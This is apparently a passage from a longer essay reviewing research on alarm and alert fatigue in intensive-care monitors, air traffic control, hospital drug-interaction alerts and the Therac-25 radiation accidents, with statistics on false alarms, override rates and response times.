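The warnings people heeded most were rare and nearly always justified. A consent-to-fire prompt appears for every target, and approving it is usually correct. The closest match in the browser data is Chrome's old connection warning, which people had often found they could safely ignore. Nearly half of the clicks through that warning came within a second and a half.

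## Alarms on hospital monitors

Nurses in intensive care hear alarms every few minutes, whereas browser users see a warning perhaps once a month. Most of the alarms need no action. Staff who respond more slowly or not at all under these conditions are said to have *alarm fatigue*.

### A month of alarms in San Francisco

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm recorded in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would have heard one about every four minutes.

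The researchers then checked the accuracy of six kinds of audible alarm for abnormal heart rhythms, which totaled 12,671 alarms, or about 3% of all those that sounded. Four nurses with doctorates examined each one, using the heart's electrical trace from all seven available leads (each records the heart's activity from a different angle) and other signals such as blood pressure. Under their written rules, for instance, an alarm for a stopped heart was real if the patient's arterial pressure fell to near zero at the same moment, and false if any lead showed a heartbeat. When pairs of nurses rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

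They judged 88.8% of the alarms false, though the share varied widely by type.

| Alarm | Number | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping) | 158 | 68% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a run of fast beats from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 13% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 12% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a run of beats from the lower chambers at a moderate rate) | 4,361 | 5% |
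| Ventricular bradycardia (slow beats from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 3% |

A single patient produced 45% of these alarms, so the overall figure is less representative than it looks. But even if every one of that patient's alarms was false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

That patient's heartbeat was weak in six of the seven leads, and the monitor missed beats that were clear in the seventh. At least one lead also showed a heartbeat in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms. Pacemakers and some heart conditions change the shape of a normal beat, so the software mistakes it for a dangerous one. The monitors had a setting for pacemakers, but staff had turned it on for only a third of the patients who needed it. Movement, such as brushing teeth, could look like a lethal rhythm in every lead but one. Poor signal quality, which many hospitals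 blame, affected only 9% of the false alarms.

Other alarms were accurate but useless. One patient had a known irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody changed the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

### What a nurse learns from the alarms

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple model of how experience shapes expectations. Someone who starts with no opinion and has heard *n* alarms, *k* of them real, would estimate the chance that the next one is real as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). At the San Francisco rate, a nurse's first nine rhythm alarms would typically include one real one, giving an estimate of 18%. After ninety alarms, ten of them real, the estimate would be 12%. A nurse whose first twenty alarms were all false would estimate less than 5%. Such runs are probably common, because false alarms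 cluster in particular patients.

The chance that an alarm needs treatment is lower still. Guidelines recommend treating ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues set aside 334 real alarms from one patient, whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168 real alarms, 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, or about one in 300 of all the remaining ventricular tachycardia alarms, real and false together. Yet all 12 episodes were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died. A nurse who has learned the odds correctly will therefore think an alarm very unlikely to need treatment, even when it signals a life-threatening episode.

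### Timing the response

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm *actionable* if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By that definition, 87% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward were not actionable.

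The researchers timed how long a nurse outside the room took to enter or look in after a potentially critical alarm. They compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Recent non-actionable alarms | Alarms timed | Minutes until half were answered | Minutes until three-quarters were answered | Modelled response time in minutes (95% interval) |
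|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 (1.9–3.8) |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 (4.0–6.7) |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 (4.3–12.7) |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 (9.6–13.3) |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 (11.0–20.1) |

In intensive care, responses slowed across the whole distribution. On the ward, nurses answered half the alarms about as quickly in the busiest group as in the quietest, but took nearly an hour to answer some of the others. The difference between the middle and busiest groups was not statistically significant in either unit.

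These results are consistent with alarm fatigue but do not establish it. The sample was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A very sick child may set off more alarms and also create more work, leaving the nurse too busy to come. A nurse who has just replaced a loose sensor may know why the alarm has sounded again. Causation could also run the other way, since a problem that nobody attends to keeps setting off alarms. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changed the number of alarms without changing the patients or the workload.

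Bonafide and others published a larger study in 2017, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. They adjusted for several of these factors and found no association between response time and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. The earlier result may therefore have been partly due to workload or chance.

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary of the 2017 study, reports that nurses answered faster if they had less than a year's experience or only one patient, and a little more slowly with each hour of a shift. Experienced nurses may have responded more slowly because of years of false alarms, as the headline of HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) suggests. They may also be better at judging which alarms can wait.

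There is good evidence that nurses make such judgments. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to lethal-rhythm alarms and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. About 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and nurses responded to those in under a minute on average. In signal detection terms, these nurses had good sensitivity. They were slow to answer alarms in general but could usually tell which ones mattered, perhaps from the type of alarm and what they knew about the child. Fifty actionable alarms are too few to estimate how often nurses would miss one.

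Surveys provide little clear evidence about the effect of long exposure to alarms. *Levels and Factors of Nurses' Alarm Fatigue in Critical Care Settings* (Alkubati, Alsaqri and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 298 nurses in Saudi Arabia, found higher self-reported fatigue in those with ten or more years' experience. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. Nurses may also misjudge their own habituation, because it happens without awareness.

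### Deaths and the 2013 alert

Two American deaths in 2010 drew public attention to the problem. In one, a patient's monitor repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before his heart stopped, and nobody on the unit remembered hearing the alarms. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. In the other, a man with a head injury had a racing heart and falling blood oxygen for an hour before staff responded to a further alarm. He had stopped breathing by then.

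In its 2013 alert *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related incidents reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died in these incidents and 13 suffered permanent loss of function. A separate Food and Drug Administration database listed 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010.

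The alert lists alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor, but several other factors were separate problems. Staff had wrongly switched alarms off in 36 of the 98 incidents, the alarm system was missing or inadequate in 30, and the sound did not carry to all areas in 25. Some patients were therefore harmed by a lack of audible alarms. Reporting was voluntary, and the Joint Commission warned against using the figures to estimate how often such incidents occur or whether they are becoming more common.

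Its eleven recommendations deal mainly with management. Hospitals should list their alarm-equipped devices and default settings, decide when an alarm is unnecessary, and set rules for adjusting limits to individual patients. They should also inspect equipment, train staff, replace disposable sensors on schedule, check that people can hear critical alarms, and have a team review incidents. Alarm safety became a national patient safety goal the following year and remained one through 2025, according to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

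### The cry-wolf effect

In the cry-wolf effect, unlike in habituation, the nurse still notices the alarm but tends to disbelieve it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) distinguishes two forms of trust that errors can damage. False alarms reduce *compliance*, which means acting when the alarm sounds, while missed events reduce *reliance*, which means assuming that all is well when it is silent.

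In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton reported that most people in a laboratory experiment showed *probability matching*, meaning they answered about the same share of alarms as they expected to be real. If 11% of alarms are real and a nurse answers 11% of all alarms at random, the nurse will miss eight out of nine real ones.

Matching is hard to justify if nurses can't tell real alarms from false ones. Let *c* be the loss from answering an alarm, *L* the loss from ignoring a real one, and *p* the chance that the alarm is real. Answering is worthwhile whenever *pL* is greater than *c*. With *p* at 11%, a nurse should answer every alarm if missing a real one is more than nine times as bad as making a check, which it usually is in a hospital. But at one minute per check, answering every audible alarm in the San Francisco study would have taken a nurse with two patients about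 a quarter of each shift, so *c* includes the care other patients go without. Some nurses who seem to distrust the alarms may in fact lack the time to answer them.

Air traffic control provides the main counter-evidence. When software predicts that two aircraft will come too close, it shows the controller a conflict alert. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed radar tracks around 495 alerts at several American control centres. Of these, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded later. A companion paper by the same group, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered 497 alerts at five facilities and found no link between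 more false alerts and aircraft actually coming too close.

One likely reason is that controllers don't depend on the alert. They watch the same traffic on radar and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. They can also check an alert by looking at their screen, whereas a nurse may have to leave one patient to check another. But when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the alerting system yet complied with it less. Their independent view of the traffic seems to have protected them, though less so when that view was poor. An operator who sees a target only through the system that classified it may be in a similar position.

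The controllers' alerts were also more accurate than the nurses' alarms. Roughly half were true, so distrusting them would often have been a mistake. The centres may also have been too similar to reveal a modest effect. Other systems can be much less accurate. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months, and expert reviewers classed all but two as false, so the American result offers little reassurance about a system like that.

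Not everyone accepted that the American alerts were good enough. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in high-altitude traffic were a nuisance. They based this partly on whether and when controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have counted as a nuisance. They had recommended changes to the alert software in 2007. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes, except to help with conflicts that are hard to visualise.

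Controllers and hospital nurses may differ less than they first appear to. Controllers ignored more alerts where more were false, as people who can recognise false alerts should. The nurses in the 2017 study also responded slowly to most alarms but quickly to the actionable ones.

### Reducing alarms, and what happens afterwards

Changing default settings is the simplest way to reduce alarms. After Drew and colleagues counted the alarms at their hospital, it silenced the one for accelerated ventricular rhythm, because guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm. The researchers expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total. Adjusting limits for individual patients could remove far more in extreme cases, such as the patient with 211 alarms an hour. The researchers proposed that monitors prompt nurses to make these changes, for instance to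 raise the heart-rate limit. Hospitals would need to check how nurses respond to these prompts, since nurses might come to accept every suggestion.

A short delay can remove alarms for problems that correct themselves. In an analysis of past recordings that Drew and colleagues cite, lengthening the delay on blood-oxygen alarms from 5 to 15 seconds cut them by 70%. But a delay can also postpone the alarm for a real emergency. In San Francisco, requiring ventricular tachycardia to last 10 seconds before the alarm sounded would have removed 85% of the real alarms for it. A 30-second requirement would have removed 93%, but staff would have learned of twelve life-threatening episodes 30 seconds late.

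Fresh electrodes probably prevent fewer false rhythm alarms than their prominence in hospital guidance suggests, because so few of those alarms came with a poor signal. Better software looks more promising. Using every lead to detect heartbeats could have avoided about 2,250 false asystole and pause alarms, a fifth of all the false alarms the nurses identified.

These figures are mostly projections from recorded alarms, and do not show that staff would respond better to the alarms that remained. MDedge's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times* (2017) reported that a programme at Harlem Hospital in New York cut alarms in intensive care, but response times did not improve. A physician commenting on the results said responses had become significantly worse. Afua Kunadu, who presented the study, thought it might take years to "recondition clinicians" to expect alarms to matter.

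Laplace's rule shows why relearning could be slow. Suppose a nurse has heard 1,000 alarms, 111 of them real, and the hospital then improves its monitors so that half of all alarms are real. After 100 more alarms, the nurse's estimate of the chance that an alarm is real would have risen only from 11% to about 15%. It would reach 30% only after more than 900 alarms from the improved monitors. People who give more weight to recent experience would adjust faster, particularly if someone told them that the monitors had changed.

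Other programmes tried to improve nurses' response to alarms directly. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), a before-and-after study, found that the share of alarms nurses handled effectively rose from 39% to 47% when they received an alarm-management manual. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (2018), a smartwatch that helped nurses sort alarms cut the median response time to actionable alarms from 8.1 minutes to 3.3. Both results measure nurses' behaviour, not whether fewer patients came to harm.

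The number of alarms is an especially poor substitute for that measure, because it also falls when staff silence alarms they should have checked. Zhu and colleagues interviewed 27 Chinese intensive-care nurses in 2025. One said that if the same alarm had sounded for days, "I would just press the button to silence it." Another described a colleague who had silenced a blood-pressure alarm and had her back to the patient when the pressure dropped. The team resuscitated the patient, whose recovery was "less than ideal".

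## Safety alerts when doctors order drugs

When doctors order a drug on a hospital computer, they have usually already decided to give it. Software then checks the order against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies. If it finds a conflict, it interrupts the doctor, who has to cancel the order or *override* the alert (dismiss it and go ahead). *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical version at a Baltimore hospital. When the doctor tried to sign the orders, a window opened with buttons marked "Erase Order" and "Override".

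A drug alert resembles a consent-to-fire prompt more than a monitor alarm does, because a trained professional has to confirm an act they already intend. Overriding an alert without reading it is a form of reflexive approval. But unlike a consent-to-fire prompt, a drug alert appears only when the software finds a possible problem.

### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

Doctors override most of these alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) put the average override rate for drug interaction alerts at 79.8% (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues reviewed 34 studies in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* and found rates from 55% to 98%. In the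 largest study, prescribers at ten American sites overrode 91% of 3.1 million alerts.

Labelling an alert as severe does not stop prescribers from overriding it. Between 2019 and 2021, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts that the hospital classed as "very severe", according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. Figures in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, published in August 2026, show that doctors at another hospital left 59% of flagged prescriptions unchanged.

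Many of these overrides were probably correct. When pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed overrides of "very severe" alerts, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Half of all alerts there concerned one combination of blood thinners. The software also checked for conflicts over too long a period and did not account for relevant patient data, such as heart-trace measurements. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

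If one alert in eleven justifies action, a doctor who reads every alert and always decides correctly will override 91% of them. A doctor who overrides every alert unread will have an override rate only nine points higher, but will catch none of the dangerous orders. To tell these two doctors apart, a hospital has to count overrides of justified alerts separately.

O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. These judgments do seem somewhat related to harm. In a study that Villa Zapata and colleagues cite, adverse drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Even a small share of inappropriate overrides can matter when there are so many alerts. By one estimate, doctors in the United States dismissed 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014, about 5.5 million of them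 inappropriately, leading to some 196,600 adverse events.

There is also some evidence that doctors take the patient's condition into account. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, emergency department doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. But the two groups may have set off different kinds of alert.

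### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to distinguish two explanations for why doctors override alerts. One is *cognitive overload*, in which doctors receive more alerts than they have time or attention to sort through. The other is *desensitisation*, in which they respond less and less to an alert as it is repeated over time, much as in habituation.

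The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The records covered 326,203 drug alerts and about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. Acceptance of drug alerts was too low to fall much further, so the clearest results come from the reminders.

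Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit (95% interval 18% to 40%). Acceptance also fell by 10% (5% to 14%) for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, which are reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The share of repeats ranged from 16.5% to 35.1% among the middle half of clinicians. By this estimate, a clinician at the top of that range would accept about a third fewer reminders than one at the bottom.

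These figures compare clinicians with each other, so they do not show how one person's response changes as an alert is repeated. A repeated alert may also contain no new information. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, perhaps because they had already decided and nothing had changed.

The evidence for overload is also mixed. The number of patients and visits made no difference, and clinicians who received more drug alerts were more likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference, such as having patients who take many drugs, explains the second result. Such differences could also have affected the 30% estimate.

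Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a reminder about flu vaccination for people over 65, and many patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. They concluded that the data did not support desensitisation, but six reminders are too few for a strong test. The clinicians also already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become used to the format before the new ones appeared. In an earlier trial of alerts about recruiting patients for research, acceptance did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

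*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) reports on a single alert, which a hospital in Singapore introduced to ask doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. It reappeared each time a doctor opened the patient's record until someone answered it. Over 20 months, the alert appeared 66,049 times to 1,152 doctors, who dismissed it 91% of the time. On average they spent 5.9 seconds on it the first time and 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time. They dismissed 13% of the alerts in under a second, which is probably too fast to read them. The pattern was similar from interns to senior specialists.

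Wang and colleagues also modelled each doctor's habit of dismissing the alert. Habit strength *H* starts at zero and changes after every response:

*H*(new) = *H* + *α*(*a* − *H*)

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and *α* sets how fast the habit forms. With *α* at 0.05, twenty dismissals in a row raise *H* to 0.64. A rise of one standard deviation in *H* was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on *α*.

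This does not show that habit caused the dismissals. *H* is a running average of what the doctor did before, so it would also predict dismissals by a doctor who had a good reason to keep dismissing the alert, such as a patient who needed the catheter for weeks. Timing may also have contributed. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The fall in response time is still worrying, because doctors who dismiss an alert in under a second may recognise it correctly but are unlikely to notice if the patient's condition has changed.

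A break from an alert may reduce doctors' habituation to it. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that doctors were more likely to accept an alert about a painkiller when more time had passed since the last prescription, particularly after 409 days. This could also be because doctors have good reason to override an alert when the patient has recently taken the drug without trouble.

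### Showing alerts according to severity

Hospitals can reduce useless alerts by interrupting doctors only for the more dangerous drug conflicts. This is an early form of *risk-triggered prompt*, which appears only when a rule or model classifies a case as risky. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity, and the other displayed them all alike. At the first hospital, doctors who received the most severe type of alert had to cancel one of the orders, while those who received a moderately severe one could either cancel or give a reason for going ahead.

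Over a year and 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the site that sorted them by severity and 10% at the other. Doctors at the first site accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other, but the first site used hard stops for these alerts, so doctors could not override them. Moderately severe alerts provide better evidence because doctors could override them at both sites, and they accepted 29% at the first site and 10% at the other. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide about the study, attributes this higher acceptance to less fatigue from fewer interruptions. However, the study was not randomised, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

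In January 2014 the Baltimore hospital stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity but kept the severe ones. Knight and colleagues compared the hospital's orders from the five months before the change with those from the five months after. They used only orders that set off a single alert, so that they could tell which alert the doctor was answering.

| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
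|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate order | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but doctors may not have been paying more attention. The remaining alerts were more serious, and doctors may already have accepted such alerts more often before the change. The number of orders they cancelled because of an interaction alert fell from 398 to 175, which is an improvement only if the lost cancellations were unnecessary.

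Removing one kind of alert also did not make doctors accept the other kinds more often. Acceptance of duplicate-order alerts did not change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. Doctors still saw thousands of duplicate-order alerts and overrode nearly all of them. When an order set off several alerts, they all appeared in one window in the same font and colour. Habituation to the duplicate-order alerts could therefore have carried over to the more serious ones, as it did from the score box to similar browser warnings in *The Fog of Warnings*.

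Stronger evidence for selective alerts comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, published in 2024. The researchers randomised the order in which the units began showing alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. After adjusting for differences between patients, use of these combinations fell by 12% (95% interval 5% to 18%). Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts in the other four.

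### The hard stop that delayed treatment

A hospital can also make an alert harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose an alert about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking the two together makes bleeding much more likely. Strom called this one of the "very, very few" drug interactions that research has shown to matter.

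Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes the alert as a "nearly hard stop". The alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

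The nearly hard stop succeeded in 111 of 194 cases (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (14%) for the usual practice. But after six months the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had experienced delays in getting a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quoted Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people".

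At the control group's success rate, about 26 of the 194 hard-stop cases would have succeeded, so the hard stop prevented roughly 85 more orders. It also caused four important delays, or one for every 21 additional orders prevented. Because the trial measured prescribing, it does not show how many bleeds this prevented. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the hard stop was so obviously better that using the ordinary pharmacist intervention as a control would be unethical.

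The two drugs together are sometimes the right treatment, such as for some patients with HIV, and about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received both. The hospitals continued to have a pharmacist call the doctor, so that they could discuss the case before the order changed.

Most studies of alerts are more favourable than the trial. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' outcomes reported a benefit. One other study found harm, with surgical infections rising after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Alerts can evidently be useful even when doctors override most of them.

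### Filters based on machine learning

Severity levels depend mainly on the drugs, although the danger also depends on the patient. Machine learning can take more of the patient's record into account. *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2024) describes a model that used two years of data to predict which alerts staff would dismiss. The researchers then examined how the model made its predictions to suggest better rules for when alerts should appear.

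Hiding the alerts that doctors are predicted to dismiss is risky. If doctors routinely override an important alert without reading it, a filter trained on their responses would learn to suppress it, and even a careful doctor would never see it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that such training may perpetuate poor clinical decisions. Filters may also work less well outside the hospital that built them. Graafsma, Murphy and van de Garde (2024) reviewed earlier studies in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* and found that the filters reduced inappropriate alerts, but that no study had validated its filter elsewhere.

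Some of the most impressive results come from commercial systems. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a set of case studies published in 2026, reports that the MedAware system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rules. The alerts were five times more relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. If the last figure is a rate per alert, total prescribing changes would have fallen to about a twelfth. We can also learn little about missed cases from these comparisons, because reviewers who look only at the alerts that appeared cannot find dangerous orders that set off none.

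Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) did look for missed cases in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*. Their system combines fixed rules with a model that estimates whether an order for a blood thinner needs a pharmacist's intervention, and it shows alerts to pharmacists, not to the doctors placing the orders. During the validation periods at three South Korean hospitals, at least two pharmacists independently reviewed every blood thinner order, including those the system had not flagged.

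The system flagged 522 of 1,880 orders, including all 120 that the pharmacists judged to need intervention. With only 120 such orders, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. Each validation period lasted one to five days, too short to show how the system would cope with changes in patients or prescribing. More than three-quarters of the flagged orders needed no intervention, so pharmacists would still have many unnecessary alerts to review.

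A filter can also miss cases when hospitals let staff mute an alert for a time, as many do. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, modelled muting in a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With muting, the chance that the system ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one without it fell to 0.53, barely better than a coin toss. Patients who later developed sepsis often set off false alarms early, and muting those alarms hid later ones that came when treatment was more urgent.

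## Three accidents with a confirm or acknowledge button

Doctors who dismiss a drug alert by reflex usually do no harm, because most of the alerts are unnecessary. Accident investigators study the rare cases in which an operator pressed the button before a disaster, and their reports describe what the operator saw and believed in far more detail than hospital records do. Investigators seldom look at the thousands of similar approvals that ended well, so their reports can't be used to estimate how often approval goes wrong. The reports are more useful for working out which mechanism failed and whether a more careful operator could have prevented the harm.

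### Therac-25: one key to resume treatment

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to that article, describes a check built into the machine's data entry. The operator positioned the patient in a shielded room and set the machine's angle and the size of the treatment area by hand, then went to a console outside and typed in the prescription and the same settings. The computer compared the typed values with the machine's actual ones. If they matched, it displayed "verified". If not, it blocked the treatment.

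An operator who had set the wrong angle would probably have typed the prescribed one, and the mismatch would have exposed the error. But operators complained that typing everything took too long, so before the first machine went into a hospital, AECL changed the software to let them copy each setting from the treatment room by pressing the return key. The copied setting always matched, so the comparison could no longer catch an error in it. The step remained on the screen, and operators completed it with a quick run of key presses. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues closed a similar loophole in their typing attractor by stopping people from pasting the text.

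The machine also stopped often. After a serious error it went into "treatment suspend", and the operator had to reset it completely. After a supposedly minor one it went into "treatment pause", and the operator could resume up to five times by pressing "P", for "proceed". Many messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

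On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was about to give a man 180 rads of electrons (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). She typed "x" for X-rays, as she did for most patients, noticed the error, and moved the cursor up to change it to "e". The other values were correct, so she pressed return several times to keep them. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned on the beam. The machine paused the treatment and reported "Malfunction 54", and the display showed 6 units delivered of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P, and the same thing happened.

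Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He felt the first exposure and was getting up to find help when the second hit his arm. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient died five months later.

A software fault caused this overdose. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a change that the operator started and finished within that time. The beam kept its X-ray settings while other parts of the machine moved into position for electrons. The operator's practised typing helped to trigger the fault, because someone slower would have taken longer than eight seconds. The hospital's physicist had to rehearse the sequence before he was fast enough to reproduce the fault. But the operator had not approved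 a wrong prescription, because everything on her screen was correct.

A different fault caused the overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

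In three of the accidents, the operator then pressed P.

| Accident | What the console showed | Presses of P | Estimated dose in rads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, July 1985 | "H-tilt", no dose | 4 | 13,000–17,000 |
| Tyler, March 1986 | "Malfunction 54", a large underdose | 1 | 16,500–25,000 |
| Tyler, April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" | 0 | About 25,000 in AECL's later test |
| Yakima, January 1987 | A pause, no dose from that beam | 1 | 8,000–10,000 |

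A normal single dose is about 200 rads. The second Tyler accident helps separate the effect of the software fault from that of the habit of pressing P, because the operator, the quick correction and the message were all the same as in the first. This time the intercom worked. She heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and ran into the room without pressing P. He died three weeks later from an overdose he had received before she could respond. Care at the prompt could have spared the other patients further exposures, but not their first.

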